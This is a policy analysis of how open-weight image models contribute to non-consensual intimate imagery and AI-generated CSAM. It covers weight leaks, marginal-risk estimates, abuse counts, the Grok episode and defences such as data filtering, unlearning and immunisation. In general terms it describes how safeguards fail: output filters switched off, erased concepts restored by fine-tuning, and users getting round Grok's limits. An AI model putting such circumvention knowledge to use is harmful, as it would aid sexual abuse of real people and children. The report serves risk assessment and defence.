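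But the argument assumes that the new model is no more useful for abuse than the old ones, and this is often false. Stable Video Diffusion had been public for more than a year before Alibaba released Wan in 2025, and it accounted for a large share of the sexual discussion on Reddit. If the older model had been good enough, Wan would have made little difference, but Wan accounted for two thirds of the abusive videos in early 2026. Better safeguards on Wan could not have taken away what people could already do with Stable Video Diffusion, but they might have kept some of those people from getting anything better. How many depends on whether HunyuanVideo or another open model would have taken Wan's place.

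The point about low-skilled offenders is also weaker than it looks, because people without skill can get help. On the forum that Cui and colleagues studied, most users only made requests, and a small group of active producers fulfilled them. The most prolific made 780 items, about 3% of the total. Websites that "undress" people in photographs sell the same service, some for as little as $0.06 a picture. Someone who uses either never handles the weights, so a barrier in the model has to stop the producers and site operators, who are the most able to overcome it. A safeguard they could overcome in a weekend would protect very few victims, but one that took months and a lot of money to overcome could protect many, because so many users depend on a small number of suppliers.

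## Leaked and early versions

A developer can choose how carefully to release a model's weights only if nobody else puts them online first. A leak is the spread of weights without the developer's permission or before the planned date. It can begin with an intruder, or with someone who received the file legitimately, for example in a gated preview, and passed it on. If one partner in a joint project publishes a model and another objects, whether that counts as a leak depends on which of them had the right to decide.

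### Stable Diffusion, five days early

Stability AI announced its gated preview of Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 and offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers, as ActuIA reported. Copies soon appeared on an anonymous message board, whose users made sexual pictures of celebrities with them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this misuse to 17 August, five days before the public release, though it relies on a single news article. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate", according to a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes.

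The leaked copy presumably came from the preview, whose participants had version 1.3. The public got version 1.4. By Stability AI's count, version 1.3 had 440,000 training steps and version 1.4 had 470,000, about 7% more, so people with the leaked file had almost the finished model. They lacked the output filter and the licence. Anyone who shared the model or offered it as a service had to pass on the licence too. But users could switch off the filter, so the leak removed little protection that the release would have kept.

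Casper and colleagues wrote that Stability AI's screening of applicants "mattered very little" because the weights had already leaked. That is true of the last five days of the preview, after which the company's own release made the weights available to people with no research purpose. In the invented example with 1,000 cases of abuse a month, those five days would account for about 165 cases, but only if the leaked copies were used as widely as the published ones.

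The leak may also have led Stability AI to release the model sooner, since the company had less to gain from waiting once copies were circulating. On 18 August, ETCentric still expected a public release "in the coming weeks", and the release came four days later. However, Stability AI had promised a release "soon" when it announced the preview, and ETCentric may have repeated an old estimate.

### The theft from NovelAI

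NovelAI is a subscription service owned by the American company Anlatan. It added image generation on 3 October 2022, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that it had trained further on anime pictures. Within days, an intruder had copied the weights and some of the company's code, and both were circulating online. Unlike Stability AI, NovelAI had not planned to release its weights.

Stable Diffusion's openness made the stolen NovelAI model more useful. The two models were so alike that people could run the stolen one with tools volunteers had already written for Stable Diffusion. When NovelAI eventually published the same model, it left out some components and told users to copy them from the Stable Diffusion 1.4 release.

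Anlatan tried to stop the distribution with takedown notices. It sent two to Google on 12 November about online notebooks that distributed the files. *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face post by the anonymous user mamoretyosakukenho, reproduces their text. Hugging Face's public log, *takedown-notices*, includes another dated 22 November. On 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a page that contained download links and some of the company's server code. Anlatan had caught the page's owner once before. It also listed 23 forks of the page, because GitHub requires complainants to identify each fork separately. So almost two months after the theft, people could still find the weights through GitHub.

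Stolen weights can also survive inside other models. People often merge two image models of the same design by averaging their numbers:

θ = a θ₁ + (1 − a) θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, and a is the share taken from the first. If someone merged the stolen model equally with a second model, then merged the result equally with a third, the stolen weights would make up a quarter of the final mixture. Deleting every copy of the original file would not remove them from the merged model.

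Whether this happened to NovelAI's model is disputed. In the Hugging Face thread, mamoretyosakukenho accused the publisher of a popular anime model of using the stolen weights and claimed the publisher had confessed, but did not quote the confession. Others dismissed the post as spam. The two notices to Google do not support the accusation, because they concern notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own files and do not mention the other model.

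NovelAI published the weights itself in August 2024, 22 months after the theft. The licence file of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*, dated 20 August, allows research and personal use but forbids commercial use. By then the company had better models, which were not in the stolen file. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* gives the default portrait size as 832 by 1,216 pixels from the second anime model onwards, about two and a half times as many pixels as the first model's 512 by 768.

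### Runway publishes version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway put Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, describing the release as a leak of its intellectual property. julien-c announced the request on behalf of Hugging Face in *Report : Legal issue(s)*. He wrote that the site did not know what the two companies had agreed, marked the model as disputed, and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

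Only Runway did so in the thread. Its chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, that their research and code were already open, and that Runway had not breached anyone's rights. He thanked Stability AI for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability AI then withdrew its request, and Hugging Face closed the thread. Since neither company published an agreement there, the thread does not show who had the right to decide.

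The licence for earlier versions of Stable Diffusion allows someone who has version 1.2 to train it further and publish the result. It doesn't require them to publish it or entitle anyone else to take the new file from their computer. One commenter therefore went too far in arguing that nobody could steal any version because the licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to alter and share the earlier ones. Runway had a better case than an intruder would have had, since it had helped to make the model.

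Other commenters suspected that Stability AI had held version 1.5 back because of Eshoo's letter to the government. One predicted that the company would make sexual fakes harder to produce in future versions, and that fewer people would therefore upgrade, since version 1.4 was already public. This largely happened when the filtered version 2.0 came out the following month.

Runway's publication of version 1.5 probably changed little about what people could do, since they already had version 1.4. But it gave them an improved version of the unfiltered model shortly before the filtered one came out, and so another reason to ignore the filtered one. IEEE Spectrum later described version 1.5 as "particularly implicated" in the production of CSAM. Runway eventually took its page down, but somebody uploaded an archival copy to the same site.

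### SDXL 0.9 and Illustrious

Stability AI tried a gated preview again in June 2023, when it offered researchers SDXL 0.9 under a research-only licence. Copies were circulating outside the approved group within weeks. SDXL 1.0 followed on 26 July. Again the official release came soon after the leak, and people had good reasons to prefer it, because it was the finished version and its licence also allowed commercial use.

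SDXL 1.0, not the leaked preview, became a common base for other models. Xakep's *Прорыв или нет?* (2026), an overview in a Russian technology magazine, attributes SDXL's long dominance to hardware, since for a long time it was the only model of its kind that people could both run and train on an ordinary home graphics card. People made thousands of trained versions and tens of thousands of remixes, although the reviewer considered the original nearly unusable without them. The preview's head start of a few weeks had little to do with SDXL's dominance.

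By March 2025, version 1.0 of Illustrious, a smaller developer's series of models for drawn pictures, had leaked before its official publication. In *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series*, the developer AngelBottomless wrote that the team had always intended to publish the weights, but in stages and in a way that would pay for further work. Version 0.1 had also leaked during testing, which AngelBottomless said had interrupted the team's releases for several months.

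If this account is right, a leak can either speed up or delay an official release. A developer waiting for safety tests may see less point in waiting once copies are circulating, but one that needs income from early access may have to pause and find other funding. Such a delay most affects people who respect the licence, because everyone else can use the leaked copy in the meantime.

### Whether a leak makes the official release harmless

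Leaked weights are as permanent as published ones, but they differ in most other ways, including how far they spread and how useful they are. Officially publishing a leaked model could therefore do further harm, although its developer may argue that it can't. The developer's claim is premise 1 of the acceleration-only argument in its most favourable form, because the comparable open model is the same model and is already available.

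| | Leaked weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Links that hosting sites may remove on request | An official page that anyone can find |
| Permanence | Copies stay on private disks | Copies stay on private disks |
| Use by firms | No licence from the owner, so a risk of being sued | Whatever the licence allows |
| Tools | Existing ones, if the design is already public | Existing ones, plus official code and support from firms |
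| Updates | None from the developer | Later versions, if the developer publishes them |

Support from firms explains much of the difference in how leaked and published models spread. Replicate, Hugging Face and Apple would be unlikely to have supported a stolen file the way they supported Stable Diffusion. People without a suitable computer or much technical skill therefore get more from a published model than from a leaked one.

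Suppose that in the invented example, the leak alone would lead to 300 cases of abuse a month, compared with 1,000 after an official release. The release then adds 700 cases in the first month. If use of the leaked copies would have grown steadily to the same level over ten months, the monthly difference would shrink to zero in that time, and the release would add about 3,500 cases in total. The release would add none only if the leak had reached everyone at once.

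The baseline also depends on which decision someone is judging. On 21 August 2022, Stability AI could fairly compare publication with a world in which the leaked weights were already circulating. It could not have made that comparison on 9 August, before the preview, because no copies were circulating yet. If a leak starts with the developer's own preview, the cases that follow are part of the harm from the preview. Someone who judges the two decisions separately and leaves those cases out of the harm from the release has to count them under the preview, or they will be missing from both assessments.

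People who want to make abusive pictures probably care less about licences and official support than designers and firms do. A leak may therefore bring most of the abuse but few of the benefits, so an official release afterwards would add mainly benefits. This is a better argument for publishing after a leak than the claim that no further harm is possible. But abusers' reliance on other people's work weakens this argument. For example, the volunteers who got DreamBooth to run on home computers also made it easier to fake pictures of a particular person. If an official release attracts more such volunteers, abusers will benefit from their work too.

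The available cases do not cleanly separate the effect of a leak from that of an official release. Stable Diffusion's weights were leaked and published only five days apart, so nearly everything people did with the model happened after both. NovelAI's weights were available only as stolen copies for 22 months, which gives a longer period to examine. Even without a licence or official support, they spread far enough that Anlatan sent notices to three large companies. The official release in 2024 attracted little attention. Its page had 48 likes, and Hugging Face found too little activity to offer the model through its hosted service. Publishing weights long after a leak may therefore add very little to their spread, but this model was also almost two years old and had many newer rivals.

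### How a preview creates copies that can leak

A preview gives outsiders time to find problems before everyone has the model. If the developer hands out the weights, it also multiplies the places from which they can leak. If each of n recipients has the same small chance p of leaking the file, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly this grows.

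| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p is 0.1% | Chance of a leak if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.9% |

Stability AI had about 1,000 recipients. Keeping the risk of a leak below 10% would require each of them to have less than a one in 9,500 chance of leaking the file, and no application form can select people that reliably. The recipients would not all be equally risky, and a short preview leaves less time for a leak. But this calculation shows why a leak within a week was unsurprising, even if nearly all the researchers were trustworthy.

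Testers can do much of their work on a hosted version, without a copy of the model's weights that they could leak. They can find out what the model draws in response to ordinary prompts, whether it is biased, and how often its filter fails. Stability AI said that pictures from the testers of its hosted version had given it "numerous insights". Neither those testers nor OpenAI's outside testers of DALL·E 2 received a copy of the weights.

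Some risks are specific to open weights, however, and testers cannot find them all by using a hosted version. To learn how easily someone could fine-tune the model to produce abusive pictures, a tester has to change the weights. The developer could let a small group do this on the developer's computers, without downloading the model. That would be less convenient for researchers and more expensive for the developer, and some researchers might not want the developer to watch their work. For a model whose risks are uncertain, it would still be better than allowing 1,000 downloads.

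The harm from a leak also depends on what the developer would have done without it. Stability AI intended to publish Stable Diffusion within days or weeks, so its leak brought the release forward only a little. A leak does much more damage if the developer is still testing the model to decide whether to publish it at all, because keeping the model private is no longer an option. The developer may find a serious problem and be unable to act on it, so a preview with downloadable weights is safest when the developer has little left to learn from testing.

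Casper and colleagues argued that "the weakest access link" determines how accessible a system is. That link may be the developer itself, as at NovelAI, or one of its contractors. Landymore reported in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* that in April 2026 a small group used a restricted preview of a language model through a vendor's systems, gaining access to the service but not the weights. So choosing trustworthy researchers is not enough to protect a model's weights. The developer also has to limit which employees and suppliers can copy the file, and check that its partners are equally careful. A small mark in each recipient's copy could help trace a leak and might deter some people, but it would not get the file back.

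Partners need to agree in advance on who may publish what. Runway and Stability AI argued about this only after the model was online. A written agreement could have settled whether Runway's publication was a leak, though a leak would still have been possible.

Developers also need to protect versions that they never intend to release. Black Forest Labs made the public FLUX.1 [dev] by distillation, training it to imitate the stronger FLUX.1 [pro]. According to Xakep, this made the model fragile, and it broke down when people tried to change it substantially through further training. The company gave a partner, Krea, a raw version from before the final polishing, and Krea used it to build a model that produces more varied and realistic pictures. If such a raw version leaked, it may be much easier to adapt than the public weights, so the official release of a weaker version would not make the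 leak harmless.

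## How much harm open weights add to what was already possible

People faked intimate pictures long before anyone published or leaked the weights of an image model, so some of the abuse they now commit with open weights would have happened anyway by other means. The marginal risk of a release is only the risk it adds to what was already possible.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. The group considered the evidence of added risk weak for several kinds of misuse, but found a "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

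### What to compare a release with

In the invented example, abuse levelled off at 1,000 cases a month after a release. Suppose older tools alone would have led to 300 cases a month, and a closed service with good safeguards would have raised this to 350. The open model then adds 700 cases a month compared with the older tools, or 650 compared with the closed service. If ten equally good open models are already public, an eleventh adds almost no cases.

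All three answers are correct, so people who choose different baselines can easily misunderstand each other. A developer deciding about one release may care most about the near-zero figure, but a legislator deciding about open release in general needs the figure of 700 or 650. Most of the available evidence also concerns open models as a group.

Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail too. Anyone comparing open and closed models therefore has to check how well those safeguards work.

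### The six steps applied to intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues worked through NCII as one of two examples:

1. Identify the threat. The offenders are typically individuals or online groups who make sexual pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. Establish the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for such fakes, and face-swapping software became popular in the decade before the paper. By 2020, people had made over 100,000 sexualised pictures of women with a single chat bot.
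3. List the existing defences. Online platforms can remove pictures, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known ones. The older software had already spread too widely for anyone to withdraw it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add something. Someone can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once that version is online, people without expertise can use it. Closed developers can enforce limits that users of an open model easily get round. Several real incidents had already involved open models.
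5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally impossible to stop them spreading. They considered action against specialised versions, and against the pictures themselves, feasible.
6. State the uncertainties. Even if future models have robust safeguards, people will go on misusing those already released, partly in anonymous or encrypted places.

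The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth step, where the evidence covers what people can do but not how much more of it they do. Kamachee and colleagues describe the tools available before 2022 as slow, inflexible, hard to use or unconvincing. The chat bot complicates this account, because its users presumably needed little skill and still made many pictures. Open image models improved the quality and allowed a much wider range of scenes, but some of the people who use them to make fake nude pictures of a classmate could have done something similar in 2020.

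Kapoor and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found only one complete, a 2023 study of AI-generated CSAM by Thiel and others. The NCII study they examined did not cover existing defences or its own uncertainties. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, and that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing it and the downsides of withholding it.

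### Why political disinformation is harder to assess

The case that open weights add much to political disinformation is weaker. The disinformation study that Kapoor and colleagues examined did not cover existing defences or evidence of marginal risk. Added harm is hard to show partly because a propagandist can already put a false caption on a real photograph without using an image model.

Closed services also offer less protection here than they do against sexual fakes. An output filter can recognise nudity in a picture but not a lie in a caption written later. A generated picture of a queue outside a polling station, for example, is harmless until somebody claims that it shows fraud. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar problem in cybersecurity, where the operator of a closed model may be unable to tell a criminal looking for software flaws from an engineer who wants to fix them. Open weights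 add little harm if a closed service would have produced the same picture.

A political fake usually has to reach and convince many people to do harm, whereas an intimate fake can do harm even if it circulates only within one school. The makers of political fakes may also have more money. A government running an influence campaign could train a model or pay others to make its pictures, so it depends less on published weights than a teenager making intimate fakes does.

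Open weights let a propaganda campaign work without an account that an operator could suspend, and let it fine-tune a model on a politician whom a closed service refuses to depict. They probably add most to fakes of named politicians in compromising scenes, which resemble non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) more than ordinary propaganda. The number of these fakes does not show how much they change what voters believe.

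### Models made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, provides the most direct evidence of what people have built with open weights. They collected the public descriptions of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439 such models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads each. At least one person tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

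The researchers then examined 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that had Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names and more than minimal use. They read each name and description and judged that about 2,080 were meant to depict identifiable people, 96% of them women. These models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models. In December 2024, 44% of the new Flux adapters on Civitai were of this kind.

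These figures don't measure how many abusive pictures people made. Someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of pictures with it, and some users may want only an ordinary portrait of an actor. Uploaders gave 14.5% of the celebrity models a suggestive tag and fewer than 1% an explicit one, but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags. The count also leaves out models that people kept private or shared elsewhere.

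The study establishes a link to open weights, which counts of pictures rarely do. Each of these models is an altered version of, or an add-on to, a published model, so people could not have made and shared it in this form without the weights.

### Pictures on one forum

Cui and colleagues counted finished fakes instead. Between 27 January and 8 March 2026, they collected 80,366 posts with 49,874 images and videos from the forum they studied. For still images, they used one program to detect sexual content, another to detect wholly generated pictures, and a third to detect photographs in which only the clothing had been altered, which gave 15,902 images. They counted all 8,203 videos because more than 98% of a sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content.

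Of the people depicted, 55.8% were not celebrities (60.3% in videos). Cui and colleagues contrast this with 4.7% in earlier work, a figure from a marketplace that allowed only celebrities as targets. They infer that abusers have moved from public figures to people they know, but the difference reflects the two sites' rules more than a change over time.

The new percentage could also be off by several points, because the program that separated celebrities from others classified 88 of 100 test images correctly. Even so, many of the targets were private individuals, and requests for fakes of them outnumbered requests for fakes of celebrities by nearly three to one.

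Fakes of private people need less preparation than they once did, because a model that can edit or animate a single photograph does not need an adapter trained on many pictures of the victim. Deleting celebrity adapters would do little for these victims, though the models that edit or animate photographs are often open too.

### What lies behind a rise of 26,000%

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) announced a 26,362% rise in AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). Its analysts had found 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025:

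(3,440 − 13) / 13 ≈ 263.62, or 26,362%

The final count for 2025 was 3,443, which raises the increase to 26,385%. This percentage is very sensitive to the small 2024 count. If analysts had found 26 videos in 2024, the same 2025 total would have been a rise of about 13,100%. The case counts are more informative, and they are still serious. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, AI-generated videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos its analysts assessed in 2025.

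The trend for still images was different. The table combines several of the foundation's figures. The 2024 totals are the two-year total of 15,036 minus the 2025 figures.

| AI-generated CSAM found by the IWF | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | no figure given |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Both | about 7,000 | 8,029 | no figure given |

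The total number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images and videos rose by only 14% in 2025, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The number of still images must have fallen by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply. The figure for early 2026, from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), already exceeds the total for the whole of 2025.

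IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the video total depends on where the foundation's analysts look and what the public reports. The fall in still images may therefore mean that offenders switched to video, as analysts suspect, or that analysts spent more time where people shared videos. The foundation notes that many more open video models became available in 2025 and "may also have contributed". Its analysts saw offenders start using these models immediately, but the foundation does not record which model produced each video.

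### Reports, visitors and victims

Online platforms in the United States must report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. This fourteenfold rise does not show how much the number of pictures or victims grew, since the reports also cover grooming guides and apps that undress people in photographs. Reports may have increased because offenders are more active, platforms search harder, or staff have learned to recognise generated material.

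Neither the CyberTipline totals nor the foundation's counts show which model made an image. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the model is hard to identify because people who share generated images rarely disclose how they made them. Some developers add watermarks, but studies have produced conflicting results on whether fine-tuning removes them. The developer of an open model therefore has to infer misuse from downloads, altered versions and images that become public.

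Visitor counts for undressing websites also don't show how many of the sites run on open weights. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of over 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers in September 2023, and Mai and colleagues cite a later count of more than 40 million a month. The two counts may cover different sites, and neither measures how many pictures visitors made. Kamachee and colleagues believe, though, that tools built around open models made dozens of these sites possible.

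Surveys come closer to counting victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, of whom 2.2%, or roughly 350, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The true share may be higher because some victims never find out, but others may be wrong about how an image was made. A British service that lets children have intimate images blocked received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, but CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out that ordinary image editing could account for some of them.

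### Grok, a closed system

In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X misused the image editor of the chatbot Grok to alter ordinary photographs of real people. Grok's operator, Elon Musk's company xAI, could see every request and refuse any of them.

If the estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days is right, Grok produced as many in about two hours as Cui and colleagues found on one forum over 41 days. This comparison somewhat understates the output of open weights relative to Grok, because "sexualised" is a broader category than the explicit material they counted, and that forum accounts for a small part of what people make with open weights. Grok required no graphics card or installation, and because it was built into a social network, people could post the results at once.

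The operator had been warned in May 2025, when 404 Media reported that Grok would undress women in public on X (cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). X announced limits only in mid-January 2026, after a public outcry. It said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and would block the generation of similar pictures in countries where they are illegal, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). The British regulator Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. Some users were already trying to get around Grok's restrictions that month.

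The operator of a closed service can check the uploaded photograph and the instruction before the model runs, and the result before the user sees it. It can change the service within a day of deciding to, and a stricter check then applies to everyone's next request. People who download the weights can run the model without the operator's checks.

An operator's control over a closed model is useful only if the operator uses it. OpenAI did so with DALL·E 2. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used that model on a large scale to make intimate fakes of particular individuals, although researchers did get some sexual content past its safeguards. With Grok, more than seven months passed between the first report and the new limits. Both models were closed, so the difference was their operators' policies.

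A badly run closed service can do more harm than an open model for a time, while the open model may do more in the long run. Suppose that a closed service leads to 5,000 cases of harm a month for two months, until its operator fixes it, and that an open model leads to 1,000 a month indefinitely. The open model also reaches 10,000 cases after ten months and then passes the closed service. If the operator takes two years to fix the service, the open model needs ten years to catch up.

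### How much of the harm comes from open weights

Open weights add harm most clearly through the trade in models of particular people. This trade requires outsiders to be able to alter a model and share the result, which hardly any closed service allows. The IWF's analysts have found offenders making and sharing such models of known child victims, and no legitimate operator would knowingly train one. In practice, this harm requires open weights, although nobody knows how many images come from these models.

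The forum study's detector attributed 57.7% of the wholly generated images to Stable Diffusion or Flux, and 73.8% of the videos to Wan or HunyuanVideo. Together these come to roughly 13,900 items, or 58% of the total. The detector has gaps and makes errors, so the true share from open weights could be higher or lower, and not every version of Flux is open. Open weights probably account for a smaller share of abuse elsewhere, because anyone who could get what they wanted from Grok had no need to ask on the forum.

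Attribution to a model is still not marginal risk, because some people would have used something else. If N is the number of abusive items, s the share made with open weights, and r the share of those that people would have made anyway by other means, the added harm is

M = N × s × (1 − r)

With the forum's figures, N × s is about 13,900. If a quarter of these items would have existed anyway, open weights added about 10,400. If three quarters would have, they added about 3,500. No study has measured this share, r. It depends partly on what closed services allow. While Grok accepted nearly any photograph, someone without access to an open model had an easy substitute, so r was high. When operators enforce strict rules, r falls, and more of the remaining abuse is due to open weights.

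| Harm | Part played by open weights | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models of particular people | Necessary in practice | High |
| Sexual fakes on the forum studied | Used for most of them | Moderate |
| Pictures from undressing websites | Probably used for many | Low |
| The rise in AI-generated CSAM videos in 2025 | Probably contributed | Low to moderate |
| Sexualised pictures made with Grok | None, since people used a closed service | High |
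| Political disinformation | Probably a small addition | Low |

Open weights have very likely added to intimate-image abuse, because they gave people with little skill or money an ability that the best-run closed services withheld. How much they added is much less certain. The available counts are compatible with an addition as small as a tenth of all sexual fakes or as large as half.

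## What a developer can do before releasing weights

The clearest harm from open weights comes from altered versions of a model, and developers can't control alterations once they publish the weights. Before then, they can change what the model has learned and test how easily someone could reverse the change. They can also decide who gets the weights first and on what terms.

### Filtering the training data

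Developers keep most training sets private and change many things between models, so comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of the data. To isolate it, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model several times on sets of about eight million pictures that differed only in the share of unsafe ones. Each model then made 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts chosen to provoke unsafe results. The label "unsafe" covered nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and animal cruelty.

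| Unsafe share of the training pictures | Unsafe share of the pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Removing the last 1.2% from the training data reduced unsafe output by about a fifth, but only with the provocative prompts, and did not measurably reduce picture quality. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of the pictures were unsafe regardless of the training data, so honest users would hardly notice whether a developer had filtered it.

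The share of unsafe pictures in the training set mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output in a training set of 7.94 million, but 26.2% in a set of one million. Filtering a fixed share worked about equally well at both sizes, so small developers can benefit from it too.

Even when Friedrich and colleagues discarded every picture from the training data that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate of unsafe output fell only to 13.6%. A text encoder trained for safety brought it down to 9.6%, the lowest figure they report. They suspect that the rest comes from the model's ability to combine harmless things it has learned into something harmful. Fine-tuning the cleanest model, even on entirely safe pictures, raised its unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between the cleanest and the most contaminated model.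 People often fine-tune open models for innocent reasons, so they may weaken this protection without meaning to.

To keep a model from generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), a developer has to remove illegal pictures from the training data and also remove either images of children or adult sexual content, because a model can combine what it learns from the two. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping images of children out of training sets that contain adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

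Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested whether removing pictures of children from training data works. They first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding such pictures. The best found 94% of them but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. After filtering, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained in a set of 2.3 million, and about 519,000 in a set of 34.3 million.

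The researchers then trained models of the same design as Stable Diffusion 1 from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. They asked people to judge whether the pictures showed one.

The filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of success, so at least 22% of single attempts succeeded. Filtering made success less likely and made the children in the pictures look at least six years older. But after further training, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones, and more than half of the age difference had disappeared. Filtering made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict one particular child.

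Better detection would not have solved this. To imitate a perfect filter, Creţu and colleagues chose a cartoon character that had not existed when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. No prompt they tried made the model draw it. After fine-tuning, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character as requested. They concluded that filtering offers limited protection to closed models and "no protection to open-weight models".

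*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead describes filtering as one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the framework compares filtered models with models that developers patched after training, whereas Creţu and colleagues compared them with models that had no protection at all. Much of the evidence for durability comes from language models. Kamachee and colleagues and *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* both cite a 2025 study by O'Brien and others, which filtered the text used to train such models. A language model may have to learn many facts before it becomes dangerous, while an image model may only have to learn what something looks like.

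For image models, the experiments by Creţu and colleagues are therefore the better guide, though "no protection" is slightly too strong. Glasses are a simpler addition to a picture than anything in CSAM, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over. Having to fine-tune a model first will also deter some people, though not the suppliers who make altered models for everyone else.

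Filtering out children also changed what the models did for ordinary users. One model found it harder to draw a playground, probably because most of the playgrounds in its training data had contained children. It was also more likely than the unfiltered model to produce stylised pictures of women, such as paintings. A more cautious filter removed some of these side effects but caused others. For the public version of GLIDE, OpenAI removed all images of people from the training data. That model could not draw people, which made it safer but useless for most purposes.

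### Unlearning and resistance to retraining

A developer can try to remove an ability from a trained model through unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress that ability and leave the others intact. Unlearning costs far less than starting again with filtered data, but it tends to hide the ability instead of destroying it.

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) showed that a little fine-tuning can restore an ability that has been removed. They used a well-known unlearning method to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 forget Van Gogh's style, then fine-tuned the model on pictures in that style. It had relearned the style by step 100, and they judged it no harder to retrain than the original. Sexual content also returned quickly. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that erased concepts can return even when someone fine-tunes the model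 on unrelated pictures. It proposes blocking the weight changes most likely to bring a concept back. This seems to suit companies that want to keep their own versions clean, but a hostile user would have no reason to apply it.

*GIFT* describes a method that aims to make a model resist retraining before anyone attempts it, which its developers call immunisation. The software alternates between two kinds of training step. In one, it trains the model normally on safe pictures, so that it keeps its other abilities. In the other, it uses examples of the unwanted content and minimises

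L = −(prediction error on unwanted pictures) + β × L_noise

The minus sign reverses ordinary training for the unwanted pictures, so the model gets worse at making them. A network can produce poor pictures while its inner layers still hold the information needed to make good ones, so the second term pushes the activity of those layers towards random noise whenever the model processes unwanted content. The number β sets how much this term counts.

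Abdalla and colleagues tested the method on 26 objects, ten artistic styles and sexual content. When they fine-tuned the immunised model on sexual pictures, it produced noise or failed pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, but it could still learn a harmless subject. An earlier immunisation method also blocked sexual content but damaged the model's ability to learn harmless things. The method worked less well on Van Gogh's style. The immunised model produced nothing in his style until about step 600, then began to copy the training pictures, though it could not apply the style to new subjects.

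The test on sexual content ended at 2,500 steps, so it does not show how long the protection would last. The researchers do not claim full immunity and expect that better methods of adaptation might get round the protection. They immunised each model against only one concept, whereas a real release would need protection against many. The method also needs representative examples of the unwanted content. A developer can collect adult material but cannot lawfully collect CSAM, so protection against CSAM would have to work indirectly.

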